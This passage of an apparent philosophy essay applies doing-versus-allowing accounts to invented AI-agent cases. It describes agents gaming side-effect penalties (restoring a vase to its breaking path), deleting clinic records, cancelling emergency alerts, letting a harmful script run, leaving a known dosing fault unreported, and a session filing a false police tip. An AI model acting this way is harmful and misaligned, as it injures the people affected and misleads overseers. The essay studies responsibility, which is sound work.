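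If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it did not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, agents trained this way with two of the three distance measures took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing throughout, solved this problem because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it caused a different problem in a second simulation, where the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a side effect, and under several versions of the penalty the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues eliminated this behaviour with a stepwise baseline, which is the state the world would have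 reached if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action only.

The stepwise baseline closely resembles Donagan's test and shares its problems, including that doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee itself. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes a similar point about driving on a highway and calls the design of safe baselines for such tasks an open problem.

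The verdict can also depend on which step we examine. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that accelerates a car along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. Once the car is moving, though, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to brake. Donagan's test likewise implies that the agent did the harm if we examine the step where it accelerated, but allowed it if we examine the step where it failed to brake.

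Researchers have also disagreed about whether the baseline should be an idle agent or no agent. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed a baseline in which nobody ever switches the AI on, while Krakovna and colleagues used an agent that is present but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that these baselines can differ because an agent's mere presence can change its surroundings. Withheld Approval is an example if the calls went out automatically until the firm installed the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call performance detrimental if its expected value is lower than in a world without the agent, which they model separately from any action the agent could take, including doing nothing. This seems the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to install an agent, but it doesn't assess what a session did at a particular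 step.

### "It would have happened anyway"

A reader commented on Krakovna's post that causing a death through inaction seems intuitively different from avoiding one through inaction. Krakovna replied that the do-nothing baseline is like a world where nobody deploys the agent, and that if someone dies in that world, the agent isn't responsible. Defenders of the doctrine have argued similarly that if something bad happens in a world without you, you are not responsible for it. If you are then added to that world and everything goes on as before, you seem to have contributed nothing, so you still seem not to be responsible.

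Bennett thinks this is a muddle. If a person's agency played no part in causing a harm, he did not act wrongly in connection with it. But he may have acted wrongly even if the harm would also have occurred without his agency. Someone who could have prevented a harm and chose not to did exercise his agency, and the harm was a consequence of how he exercised it. Bennett says that "I could have prevented it, but I didn't" is not significantly like "I had nothing to do with it". He does not claim to have proved that Donagan's distinction has no moral weight, but he sees no reason to think it has any and thinks those who disagree should give one. If nobody had installed the agent in Unsent Report, it could not have warned anyone about the heater. But the landlord did install it, and it read that the heater was still in use and could have said so in its final summary.

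## Comparing the other ways the agent could have behaved

Donagan's test compares the agent's conduct with a single alternative, while Bennett's own account compares it with everything else the agent could have done at that moment. On Bennett's account, the agent did the harm if only a few of those alternatives would have led to it, and allowed the harm if nearly all of them would have.

Bennett explains the account with an unbraked vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In one story, a man pushes the vehicle and it rolls over the edge. In another, it is already rolling, and he fails to put a rock in its path. For each story, Bennett takes everything about the man's surroundings that helps to explain the crash and looks for the weakest, or least informative, fact about his conduct that completes the explanation. In the rock story, that fact is that he did not put the rock in the way. The fact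 that he turned and walked away would also complete the explanation, but it is more informative than necessary. In the pushing story, we need to know that he pushed the vehicle hard enough to start it moving. No fact about what he didn't do is enough, since learning only that he did not stand on his head, for example, doesn't let us tell what will become of the vehicle.

Bennett then asks whether that fact is positive or negative. Grammar can't settle this, because the same fact can be put with or without the word "not". He invents a verb, "pormit", for not putting something in a vehicle's path. We can then report the man's failure to put the rock there without a negative word, by saying that he pormitted the vehicle with the rock. Bennett therefore pictures all the ways the man could have moved at that moment, including keeping still, as points in a square. Each fact about his movements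 covers the points where it is true. A negative fact covers nearly the whole square and so conveys very little, while a positive fact covers a small patch and conveys a lot.

This explains why people summarise the account as a question about "most of the ways" the agent could have behaved. The vehicle would have crashed after any movement that left the rock where it was, so the weakest fact that explains the crash is that the man made one of those movements. That fact covers exactly the part of the square in which the vehicle crashes, and it is negative if that part is nearly the whole square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* say that the summary leaves out important detail. One such detail is that, according to Bennett, his question has no answer unless one part of the square is much larger than the other.

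### Measuring the alternatives

Bennett compares the two parts of the square by giving equal space to equally specific facts. Counting points wouldn't work, because each part contains infinitely many. Drifting north-east at five miles an hour is as specific as drifting south-west at seven, if the margins of error are the same. This method works for movement because there are objective measures of space and time, but not for colours, because we have no objective way to decide whether "shocking pink" is as specific as "royal blue".

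To show that the man had relatively few ways of saving the vehicle, Bennett divides them into a few dozen kinds of push and kick. He pairs each one with an "echo", a very similar movement that misses the rock. The echoes take up as much of the space of possible movements as the rescues do, but they are only a tiny part of the movements that let the vehicle crash, because most of those movements look nothing like an attempt to move a rock.

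Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, objects that this measure gives odd results. If a man's top speed is *M*, his possible velocities on flat ground form a disc with area π*M*². Those no faster than half his top speed form a smaller disc with area π*M*²/4. The faster velocities therefore fill three-quarters of the larger disc, so moving at more than half speed counts as negative, which seems wrong. If Bennett replied that three-quarters is not nearly the whole, the example could use a tenth of top speed instead, since velocities above that fill 99% of the disc.

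Pruss's disc differs slightly from Bennett's measure. In the disc, the patch for seven miles an hour is 40% larger than the patch for five, but Bennett treats them as equal. If equal margins always get equal space, moving at more than half the maximum speed takes up exactly half of the space. So even for bodies, the sizes depend on how we interpret "equally specific". This hardly matters for the vehicle, where one part is far larger than the other under any sensible measure, but it could change the result in a closer case.

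Bennett discusses his own doubts about the measure in a section of *The Act Itself* (1995). He considered making the space depend on how probable or how difficult the behaviour was, but couldn't get either idea to work. He also considered mapping what a person could do with his money, such as buying bonds or giving it to a village, instead of the ways he could move, but gave this up because he couldn't extend it beyond the cases that suggested it. He admitted that his measure doesn't cover behaviour that consists in directing one's thoughts rather than moving. He thought this mattered little in practice because such behaviour plays a small part in our lives, but everything an AI agent does falls outside the measure.

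### Counting an agent's options

One substitute for bodily movements is the agent's list of tool calls. Suppose the alarm agent has five: cancel the alert, forward it to the emergency services, message the building's office, write a log entry, and wait. Nobody is in the office to read a message. These options and the figures that follow are invented.

In Cancelled Alert, the call for help goes out unless the agent cancels it. Cancelling is the only one of the agent's five options that leads to the death, so the agent did the harm. In Withheld Approval, forwarding the alert counts as approving it, and the other four options lead to the death, so the agent allowed the harm. Donagan's test gives the same results.

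Suppose a developer replaces the single cancel command with ten, one for each reason code, such as "duplicate" or "false alarm". Ten of the 14 options in Cancelled Alert now lead to the death, so by a simple majority the agent allowed it, even though it cancelled the same call with the same result as before. Splitting the forward command into ten priority levels has the opposite effect on Withheld Approval, where only four of the 14 options now lead to the death.

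We could instead weight each option by the probability that the model would choose it. Splitting the cancel command into ten reason codes would then make no difference, because the codes would share the command's original probability. But if the model had a 0.9 probability of cancelling, options that lead to the death would carry 90% of the weight, and the agent would again count as merely allowing it. As with the counterfactual test, the stronger a model's tendency to cancel calls for help, the less any cancellation counts as doing harm.

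| How we weigh the options | Cancelled Alert: share leading to death | Withheld Approval: share leading to death |
|---|---|---|
| Five calls, equal weight | 1 of 5 (did) | 4 of 5 (allowed) |
| Ten versions of "cancel" | 10 of 14 (allowed) | 13 of 14 (allowed) |
| Ten versions of "forward" | 1 of 14 (did) | 4 of 14 (did) |
| Five calls weighted by probability: 0.9 for "cancel", 0.025 for each of the others | 0.9 (allowed) | 0.975 (allowed) |

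Bennett's wording about the weakest fact prevents only part of this trouble. In Cancelled Alert, the weakest fact that explains the death is that the agent cancelled the alert, whichever code it used. Adding codes does not change that fact, and "it cancelled with code seven" contains more than the explanation needs. But whether the fact is positive still depends on how much of the space it covers, which the wording doesn't specify.

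His requirement that the division be very uneven helps a little. *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* (Woollard 2010) describes the account in terms of a "small" and a "very large" proportion of the agent's options. Ten in 14 is about 71%, which is not very large, so on this stricter reading the ten codes leave Cancelled Alert without a verdict instead of reversing the verdict. But four in five may not be large enough either, and then Withheld Approval never had a verdict. And a developer who wrote 100 reason codes would raise the share in Cancelled Alert to 100 of 104, or 96%.

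The rule about equal specificity would stop the splitting altogether if we could apply it to commands. Cancelling with code seven is more specific than just cancelling, so the ten codes should share the space that the original command had. But to know how large that space was, we would have to know whether "it cancelled the alert" is as specific as "it wrote a log entry". A log entry can contain almost anything, and we have no obvious scale for comparing the two descriptions.

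### When silence is the rare option

Critics have often attacked Bennett's account with cases about keeping still. In one case, Henry is in a sealed room with fine metallic dust in the air. If he keeps still, the dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. If he moves at all, Bill will live. Almost everything Henry could do would save Bill, so on Bennett's account he does harm by keeping still. In a companion case, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry makes any movement. Almost everything he could do would then kill Bill, so on Bennett's account he merely allows Bill to die if he waves an arm.

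Both verdicts seem backwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn argues that they also conflict with moral judgments. It seems permissible for Henry to keep still in the dusty room if that is the only way to save five other people, but not to wave his arm in the other room for the same purpose.

Bennett accepts the verdict about the dust and tries to explain why people resist it. Keeping still is usually one of many ways to fail to prevent something, and it takes work to invent a case where it is almost the only way to produce a result. He thinks people see Henry motionless and wrongly assume his case is the usual kind. He also asks us to imagine Henry sweating and straining to keep still because he wants the explosion. That feels more like doing something, but the strain may be what persuades us, since Donagan's test also counts straining to keep still as doing.

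Bennett also has an example of a man who finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. The slightest movement would let her breathe again, but he stays still and she suffocates. Most people would say he killed her, so a person can do harm by keeping still.

However, this doesn't show that Henry kills Bill. Howard-Snyder, in the 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, agrees that a motionless person can kill but still rejects Bennett's verdict on cases like the dust. She imagines a camper who sees a raccoon eating his food and decides not to ring a nearby bell that would scare it off. He allows the raccoon to eat. She then surrounds him with bells, so that any movement would make a noise, and he keeps still. She thinks he still allows it. Her explanation is that the sitter's body presses on his victim, while no force passes from the camper to the raccoon. This seems a good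 reply to Bennett, because the extra bells change only how many of the camper's movements would have saved his food.

Engineers deliberately build systems like the dusty room. A watchdog is a program that takes some action if it stops receiving a regular signal from another program. Suppose a badly designed one shuts off a laboratory's ventilation unless an agent sends it a message every minute, and any message will do. The agent sends nothing and someone dies. On Bennett's account, the agent did the harm, because silence was the only output that would have led to the death. If the watchdog accepts only one exact password, nearly every output leads to the death, so an agent that stays silent merely allows it. Another system, like the motion detector, might shut off the ventilation if anything arrives on a certain channel. An agent that sent a routine status message there would merely allow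 the death.

Bennett's defence is in one respect more convincing for software than for people. A person who keeps still seems to be doing nothing, but a language model usually ends its turn by selecting a token that marks the end, much as it selects any other token, so there is less reason to treat its silence as special. It is still odd that changing which messages the watchdog accepts can turn the same silence from doing harm into allowing it. A defender of the doctrine can't accept this, though Bennett can, because he thinks the distinction has no moral importance.

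### Sassan, Baxter and the backup agent

Howard-Snyder's best-known objection concerns two assassins. Sassan is about to shoot Victor, while Baxter watches from across the street, ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this and could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots Victor and kills him instantly. If Sassan had done almost anything else, Baxter would have killed Victor. Bennett's account therefore implies that Sassan merely allowed Victor to die, even though he shot him.

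Bennett replied in correspondence that the upshot is that Victor died at a particular time, not just that he died, which nobody could prevent for ever. Under most of Sassan's alternatives, Victor would have died slightly later. Howard-Snyder changes the story so that Victor is exposed for only a fraction of a second and Baxter has a faster gun. Baxter can then wait until Sassan has missed his chance and still kill Victor at exactly the same time.

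In *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*, Sepielli states Bennett's view in terms of a harm that happened "when and how" it did, so we might also include the particular bullet in the upshot. Howard-Snyder also answers this, by supposing that Baxter has a switch that would fire Sassan's gun if Sassan did not. Making the upshot "Victor was killed by Sassan" begs the question, as the similar reply about Franz and Hans did.

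A backup system in software can play the same role as Baxter. Suppose that in Deleted Records a second agent checks whether the delete command has succeeded and repeats it if it has failed. The first agent could have switched the backup off, but it ran the command instead. The records would still have been lost under nearly all its other options, so on Bennett's account it merely allowed their loss. His reply about timing doesn't help here, even if the log shows that the backup would have deleted the records 30 seconds later. Dying sooner is part of what was bad for Victor, but the harm to the patients was missing treatment, which a 30-second delay would not have prevented.

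The result is even stranger if the first agent could not have stopped the backup. *Positive and Negative Relevance* (Bennett 1983) says that a person's conduct is relevant to an outcome only if it can affect whether the outcome occurs or how probable it is. The agent would then have neither done nor allowed the loss, even though its own command deleted the records. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* makes the same point by putting Baxter behind a bulletproof shield. Sassan can no longer save Victor, but if he shoots Victor, he still does him harm.

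According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard later repaired Bennett's account much as she had repaired the counterfactual tests, by asking about the agent's conduct instead of the harm. If the relevant fact is that Sassan pulled the trigger, very few of his possible movements would have left it true, so the fact is positive and he did the harm. But the repair needs a new way of finding the relevant fact. Bennett's method picks out the weakest fact that makes Victor's death certain, which, with Baxter waiting, is roughly that Sassan did not stop Baxter. In *Most Ways I could Move*, Woollard calls Bennett's account one of the most promising analyses of the difference between action and omission. It may be better suited to that distinction, since it could classify a trigger pull once some other account had identified it as the relevant fact.

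### Free text and fixed menus

For a language model, the closest equivalent to a bodily movement is probably a string of tokens. Two strings of the same length are equally specific in an obvious sense, whatever they mean. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and that cancelling an alert takes an exact sequence of five. If every string counts equally, only one in 10²⁵ begins with a cancellation. Requiring a reason code can only reduce that share, because the model must then get another token right. There are echoes here too, such as a misspelled cancel command that the program rejects.

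Most of these strings are gibberish, but most of the points in Bennett's square represent purposeless movements too. If the program ignores gibberish, nearly every string in Cancelled Alert lets the call go out, and nearly every string in Withheld Approval leaves it unapproved. The agent therefore did the harm in Cancelled Alert and allowed it in Withheld Approval, and no list of reason codes could reverse these classifications.

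Deleted Records also counts as doing harm if there is no backup agent, because very few of the strings the agent could have produced would delete a clinic's records. It still counts as doing harm if we describe the disaster as a failure to check the database. The failure to check doesn't explain the loss by itself, because the records would have survived if the agent had neither checked nor deleted anything.

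In Wrong Dose, few of the strings the chatbot could have written would have persuaded the person to take a dangerous dose, so the chatbot did the harm. The person's decision to take it does not change this, because Bennett thinks someone who persuades another person to kill is positively relevant to the death, even though he isn't the killer. But suppose the chatbot could only fill in a number from 1 to 100 milligrams, and any dose above 10 would make the person ill. Then 90 of its 100 possible answers would lead to the illness, and giving the same wrong number would count as allowing harm.

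In Unsent Report, very few of the strings the agent could have written would have warned anyone about the heater, so on Bennett's account the agent allowed the poisoning. The agent had read about the heater, but that doesn't affect the verdict. Bennett counts a person as negatively relevant to an open railway gate if he could have closed it and did not, even if he had no idea that he could. Bennett wants to consider ignorance separately, as a possible excuse. But if the agent had to end by ticking either "hazard found" or "no hazard found", half of its options would have led to the poisoning, and Bennett's question would have no answer.

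A finite list of options therefore makes the account less determinate for software than for bodies. It removes the problem of counting infinitely many points, but the size of each option depends on how a developer divided up the commands. Bennett noticed a similar problem with people. A small range of movements might be nearly everything a disabled person can do, so we can't classify his conduct without knowing what else he could have done. Developers can restrict a model's options in a similar way by blocking every token that would not form a valid command. If the only valid commands are "cancel" and "forward", the account gives no verdict on an agent that cancels the alert, though the same command counted as doing harm when the agent could write free text.

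When the agent can output free text, the verdicts are stable only if the program ignores output it can't parse. If the alarm program treated every message it couldn't parse as a cancellation, nearly every string would lead to the death, and an agent that sent a correctly spelled cancel command would count as merely allowing the death.

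## Separating action from inaction, including processes left running

Sassan's case is a problem for Bennett because Baxter was waiting across the street to kill Victor, so we can explain Victor's death without knowing that Sassan pulled the trigger. Quinn avoids this problem by asking how the agent itself contributed to the harm, regardless of who else was ready to cause it. On his account, an agent did the harm if its most direct contribution was an action, and allowed the harm if that contribution was an inaction, meaning a failure to prevent it. Sassan's most direct contribution was pulling the trigger, so he did the harm. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* includes a variant in which Sassan makes a daisy chain instead and leaves the shooting to Baxter. He then contributes only by failing to prevent Victor's death, so he merely allows it.

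The account works equally well when a backup system would have caused the same harm. If an agent's delete command destroys a clinic's records, that command is the agent's most direct contribution to the loss, even if a second agent would have repeated it 30 seconds later. It also makes no difference how many other copies of the model would have sent the same command.

### Finding the most direct contribution

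People usually contribute to a harm in several ways at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn ranks these contributions by how directly they explain the harm. If one contribution helps to explain the harm only because it explains a second contribution, the second is more direct.

Suppose a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital when she sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If she stops to free him, the two men will die. She drives on, and the boulder kills Charlie. Driving on was an action, but it explains his death only because it explains why she didn't free him. If she had stopped for a picnic instead, the rest of the explanation would be the same. Her most direct contribution was not freeing him, so she allowed his death. If instead the boulder were blocking the road and she pushed it towards Charlie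 to get past, the push would be her most direct contribution, and she would have done the harm.

This ranking helps with Deleted Records, which we could describe as either a deletion or a failure to check the database. The missing check explains the loss only because it explains why the agent sent the command to the wrong place. The command is therefore the more direct contribution, and the agent did the harm. The chatbot in Wrong Dose also did the harm. It may have failed to look up the drug, but that failure explains the illness only because it explains why the chatbot wrote the wrong number. The agent in Cancelled Alert did the harm too, since cancelling the call was an action and Quinn makes no general exception for actions that remove a protection.

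We can use the ranking to decide which contribution to look at, but not whether that contribution is an action. Quinn thought the difference between action and inaction needed no further analysis, and said only that harm can come from the existence of one of the agent's actions or from the absence of an action the agent might have performed. Bennett objected that this doesn't help unless we already know which ways of behaving are actions. It doesn't explain why failing to free Charlie isn't an action, or why pushing the boulder isn't merely the absence of a different action, leaving it where it was. Few people would hesitate to call pushing the boulder an action, but they have more reason to hesitate in cases involving software.

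### Refusing, waiting and stopping

A language model is always producing something while it runs. If it refuses a request, it writes a message. Some agent software includes a command for waiting, which the model calls just as it calls a delete command. To stop, the model usually has to select the token that ends its turn. If every output is an action, then a running model never fails to act. The simple view that doing harm is acting would then imply that the model does every harm it could have prevented.

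Quinn's ranking blocks this conclusion in most cases. Suppose a man whose friend is bleeding heavily asks a chatbot how to stop it. The chatbot replies that it can't give medical advice, and the friend dies. The reply explains the death only because it took the place of instructions. Any other reply without instructions, such as a poem or a blank message, would explain the death equally well. The chatbot's most direct contribution to the death was not giving instructions, so it allowed the death.

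A slightly different reply could reverse the verdict. If the chatbot adds that such bleeding normally stops by itself, and the man therefore doesn't call an ambulance, the content of the reply helps to explain his death, because he would have called if the message had been blank. The chatbot has contributed by an action, although it still hasn't answered his question. The same would be true if it asked him to wait while it looked something up, and he did.

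Issuing wait commands can also count as either doing or allowing harm. Suppose the agent in Withheld Approval never answers the alert but repeatedly calls a command that pauses the agent for a minute. Ordinarily these commands would explain the death only by explaining why the agent gave no approval, so the agent allowed the harm. But suppose the alarm software reserves each alert for the agent handling it, and every wait command renews the reservation. If a human operator would otherwise have seen the alert and called for help, the wait commands kept the alert from the operator, and the agent did the harm.

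Ending a turn usually changes nothing outside the conversation. But some programs might take the end of a turn to mean the work is finished and publish whatever code the agent has written. An agent that stops halfway through a repair would then release faulty code by stopping.

In all these examples, Quinn's account gives a single verdict once we know what happened to the output. Besides the model's text, we may need to know the reservation rule, or whether the man would otherwise have called an ambulance.

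In Unsent Report, the agent wrote at length about the landlord's other files. That writing explains the poisoning at most by explaining why the agent wrote nothing about the heater. The agent's most direct contribution to the poisoning was not reporting the danger, so it allowed the harm.

Bennett's account gave no verdict when the agent had to tick either "hazard found" or "no hazard found". On Quinn's account, the verdict depends on what the landlord did with the form. If he read "no hazard found" and cancelled an inspection that would have caught the fault, the tick helped cause the poisoning, so the agent did the harm. If nobody ever read the form, ticking the wrong box only left the landlord without a warning, so the agent allowed the harm.

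These verdicts still rely on our recognising an inaction when we see one, as Bennett complained. In Withheld Approval, for example, someone could say that the agent "kept the alert in the queue", which sounds like an action. Woollard's suggestion of applying a counterfactual test to the agent's conduct only partly helps. Under that test, not forwarding the alert is an inaction but "keeping" it is an action, because a session that never existed could not have kept anything. To get the right answer, we first have to decide, without using the test, that "kept" means no more here than "did not forward", though that seems easy enough in this case.

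### Harm through a process the agent could stop

On Quinn's account, an agent's most direct contribution to a harm can be the action of an object, such as a train, so doing harm is not simply the same as acting. In his case Rescue III, an agent is riding a train to save five people who will otherwise soon die. The train runs by itself. The agent sees a man trapped on the track ahead and could pull a cord to stop the train, but freeing the man would take too long to save the five. He doesn't pull the cord, and the train kills the man.

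The agent only failed to stop the train, but Quinn thinks the agent did the harm. The agent needed the train to continue, and Woollard quotes Quinn as saying that "by deliberately not stopping it, you do have it continue". Quinn's conditions for doing harm through an object are that the agent controls the object and intends its harmful action.

The condition about intention requires only that the agent intend the movement of the train that kills the man, not that he want the man dead. Quinn contrasts Rescue III with a case in which, after an explosion on board, the agent sets the train to run automatically and goes back to treat five wounded passengers. He then learns that a man is trapped far ahead, but if he returns to the cab to stop the train, the passengers will die. If he stays with them, Quinn says, he merely allows the man's death, because his plan would work just as well if the brakes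 came on by accident, whereas in Rescue III an accidental stop would ruin the plan.

Woollard agrees that a person can do harm through an object without moving, but she rejects Quinn's two conditions, control and intention, as a test for it. In her case Rolling Log, someone sees a log rolling down a steep hill towards his enemy. He could block it with a large stone, but he does nothing because he wants his enemy to be hurt. He has some control over the log and intends it to hit the man, but he seems only to allow the harm, which suggests that meeting both conditions is not sufficient for doing harm.

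In Woollard's other example, a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver, distracted or too frightened to react, fails to swerve. The driver doesn't intend the car to keep going, but we would still say that she did the harm, so intention doesn't seem necessary either. According to Woollard, people regard the driver as doing whatever the car does because they treat the car as an extension of her body.

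Quinn might reply that the man in Rolling Log doesn't really control the log. But Quinn thinks it makes no difference in Rescue III whether the agent is driving the train or standing beside a brake on the track. It is hard to see why someone beside a brake controls a train if someone beside a stone doesn't control a log. Woollard's idea of identification fits both of her examples better. But it leaves open when an agent is identified with an object, and for a new kind of object there may be no established practice to consult.

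A script that an AI agent starts is a new object of this kind. Suppose a coding agent runs a script that deletes old files to free disk space. The agent sees from the progress messages that the script is deleting a clinic's appointment records. It could stop the script with one command but lets it finish. Starting the script was an action, and not stopping it was an inaction. Neither explains the loss only by explaining the other, so Quinn's ranking doesn't determine which is more direct.

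If the agent also did the harm by leaving the script running, this tie wouldn't matter. Quinn's question about accidental stops applies here. If the script had crashed, the disk would have stayed full, so the agent seems to intend that the script keep running. But if the script had skipped the clinic's folder and carried on, the agent might have freed enough space anyway. So the agent intended the script's harmful action if that action is the whole run, but not if it is the deletion of those particular records. This is less of a problem in the train case, because the same forward movement that takes the agent to the five also kills the man on the track.

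On Woollard's approach, we don't have to answer this question. An agent that writes a script, starts it and watches it run seems at least as closely identified with it as a driver with a car, so the agent did the harm. Now suppose that another team started the script, and the agent notices it running on the same server. The agent has permission to stop it but lets it run because it needs the disk space. On Quinn's conditions, at least if we look at the whole run, the agent does harm through a script it had nothing to do with. This closely resembles Rolling Log, and it seems better to say that the agent allowed the harm.

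An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which is another session with its own instructions. A sub-agent chooses its own steps, so it is less like an extension of the first session than a script is. If the sub-agent starts deleting the clinic's records, and the first session reads about this and lets it continue, we again have to ask about control, intention and identification. But if we count the first session and its sub-agents as a single AI agent, the deletion was one of that agent's actions, and we don't need a special rule about objects. So the verdict can depend on what we count as the agent, as it could for the alarm software in Cancelled Alert.

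### The person with the stop button

Similar questions arise about people who leave an AI agent running. Suppose the clinic's manager sees that the coding agent is about to delete the live records. She could stop it by pressing a button, but she lets it continue because she wants the disk cleared. Quinn's conditions imply that she does the harm through the agent, as long as she intends the harmful part of its work.

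If the manager misses the warning because she is on the telephone, she doesn't intend the deletion, so on Quinn's account her failure to press the button merely allows it. But the distracted driver hit the pedestrian without intending to. If the AI agent's actions count as the manager's, as the car's movements count as the driver's, then she deleted the records, even though she never touched the keyboard.

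Woollard doesn't think existing practice settles such questions, at least for driverless cars. Nobody has quite the same relationship to a driverless car as an ordinary driver has to hers. We may need conventions that specify whose behaviour the car's behaviour counts as, and one option is to treat the car as an agent in its own right. She thinks some conventions would be better than others, because some would have worse consequences or stretch the idea of action too far. She also discusses Sven Nyholm's proposal that when people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should see the machine as collaborating with them under their supervision, and hold them responsible on that basis. His description fits a manager who is ready to switch the machine off better than it fits a firm that runs thousands of sessions nobody is watching.

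Whether Anthropic submitted the false tip to the Philadelphia police could depend on the convention. Anthropic started the run, but there is no sign that anyone there wanted the session to submit that form. Quinn's conditions therefore give no reason to say that the company submitted the tip by leaving the session running. If a convention identified companies with the sessions they run, the submission would be Anthropic's doing whether or not anyone intended it.

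### Failing to undo an earlier output

Suppose the person in Wrong Dose tells the chatbot that she will take the tablets after lunch, and asks whether she can have coffee with them. The chatbot answers her question but doesn't correct the dose. It wrote the wrong dose earlier, and now it fails to prevent the illness that dose is about to cause.

Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna argue that such cases are a problem for anyone who accepts the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. In Poisoner, a woman puts a lethal dose of poison into a teapot in the morning. One person drinks from the pot at the same time every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him now. In Persson's Spasm, an agent with her finger on the trigger of a gun feels a spasm beginning in that finger. If she doesn't suppress it, the gun will go off and kill a man called Vic.

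If the poisoner gives no warning, she fails to stop her earlier act from becoming a killing, but her silence isn't itself a killing. The woman with the gun lets herself kill Vic, though not intentionally. Persson originally called the problem a paradox because the doctrine seems to permit the poisoner's silence as a case of allowing harm and forbid it as a case of doing harm. But according to a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most defenders of the doctrine contrast doing harm with *merely* allowing it. They can deny that the poisoner merely allows the death, but they then have to explain the moral status of her silence.

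Hanna argues that letting oneself do harm is equivalent neither to doing harm nor to merely allowing it. If we can save either one person or five from drowning, and had nothing to do with the danger, we should normally save the five. But suppose the poisoner can either warn her one victim or save five strangers from drowning. Hanna thinks the poisoner must warn her victim. If her silence merely allowed his death, she should save the five instead.

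For the other comparison, Hanna assumes that someone who must kill either one person or five should kill the one. He imagines that five people are about to drink from the teapot, and the poisoner can warn them only by driving along a narrow mountain path. An innocent person lies unconscious on the path, and she would have to run him over. Hanna thinks she may not do this to save the five. But if failing to warn them were equivalent to killing them, she would be choosing between killing five people and killing one, so she ought to drive on.

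The judgment about the mountain path seems firmer than the one about the poisoner. Someone might reasonably think that the poisoner should save the five drowning strangers, even though leaving her own victim to die would be terrible. If they are right, Hanna's first comparison fails, and letting oneself do harm might be morally no different from merely allowing it.

Persson doubts that a defender of the doctrine can justify a position in between. The defender could give special weight to what a person is doing now, but Persson finds it mysterious why the present should matter so much. The defender could instead give special weight to the difference between a person's own agency and everything outside it. Persson objects that this might lead the person to care more about avoiding wrongdoing herself than about the people in danger, which he finds repulsively self-indulgent. He also denies that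 it can matter morally whether a deadly twitch occurs inside or outside our bodies.

An automatic retry is a software counterpart of Spasm. Suppose an agent sends a delete command, which fails, and then realises that the command was a mistake. The program connecting the model to its tools will resend the command in a minute unless the agent cancels the retry. If that program is part of the agent, the agent is about to delete the records through something like a reflex. If the program is separate, the agent is failing to stop something else from carrying out its earlier command. Persson would presumably say that whether the program is part of the agent makes no moral difference.

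In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh (2021) takes up Persson and Hanna's challenge in a much more familiar setting than these examples, which may seem contrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that letting oneself do harm is only one way an agent can be relevant to the same harm more than once. This is common in cases involving future generations. For example, people who have already emitted carbon dioxide must decide whether to reduce the damage it will do.

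They should be common in software too, because a fault can remain in a program for a long time before it harms anyone. If Unruh is right, the chatbot both did the harm, by writing the wrong dose, and let a harm of its own making go ahead, by failing to correct the dose later. This would avoid the tie in Quinn's ranking, but it requires giving up the idea that only one contribution counts.

### When another session finds the fault

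It may be unclear whether an AI agent is the same agent over time, whereas the poisoner in the afternoon is plainly the person who filled the teapot in the morning. Suppose that on Monday a coding agent rewrites part of the program that controls a hospital's drug pumps, and introduces a fault that will double the dose when the clocks change on Sunday. On Tuesday, a new session of the same model, working on the pumps' display, notices the fault in the code but neither repairs nor reports it. On Sunday a patient receives twice the correct dose.

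If the model is the agent, the same agent wrote the fault and left it in place, as in Poisoner. If each session is a separate agent, Tuesday's session, like a visitor who finds that someone else has poisoned the tea, merely allowed a harm that Monday's session did.

Suppose Tuesday's session starts by reading notes in which Monday's session recorded that it had rewritten the dosing code. The notes don't change the classification on either way of counting agents. If the two sessions are one agent, that agent rewrote the code whether or not it remembers doing so, just as a poisoner who loses her memory still poisoned the tea. If they are separate agents, reading the notes doesn't make Tuesday's session the one that rewrote the code, just as reading the poisoner's diary doesn't make a visitor the poisoner. The notes also don't affect whether the session knows about the danger, since it has found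 the fault in both versions of the case; they only show where the fault came from.

The notes would matter if sharing a record made two sessions the same agent. John Locke held a similar view about people, that someone who can remember performing a past action is the same person who performed it. On this view, Tuesday's session lets itself do harm if it has the notes, and merely allows harm if it doesn't.

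But notes are much easier to move than memories. If an operator copied Monday's notes into a session of a competitor's model, that model would count as the author of a fault it had no part in. We could avoid this by requiring the sessions to run the same model as well as share a record. Even then, if the operator deleted the notes overnight, Tuesday's session would no longer count as the author, and a case of letting oneself do harm would become one of merely allowing it.

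Someone writing up the pump incident can describe most of it without choosing between these views. Monday's session did the harm by writing the faulty code, and Tuesday's session found the fault in time but left it there. The writer has to decide whether the two sessions were one agent only when claiming that "the agent" let itself do harm.

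## Tracing the sequence from output to harm

Quinn starts from what the agent contributed to a harm, whereas Foot works backwards from the harm. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot points out that we think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, as a coroner does when ruling on a cause of death. We can then ask how each party was related to that sequence. In the pump incident, Monday's session started the sequence that ended in the double dose, and Tuesday's session let it continue.

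### Four relations to a harmful sequence

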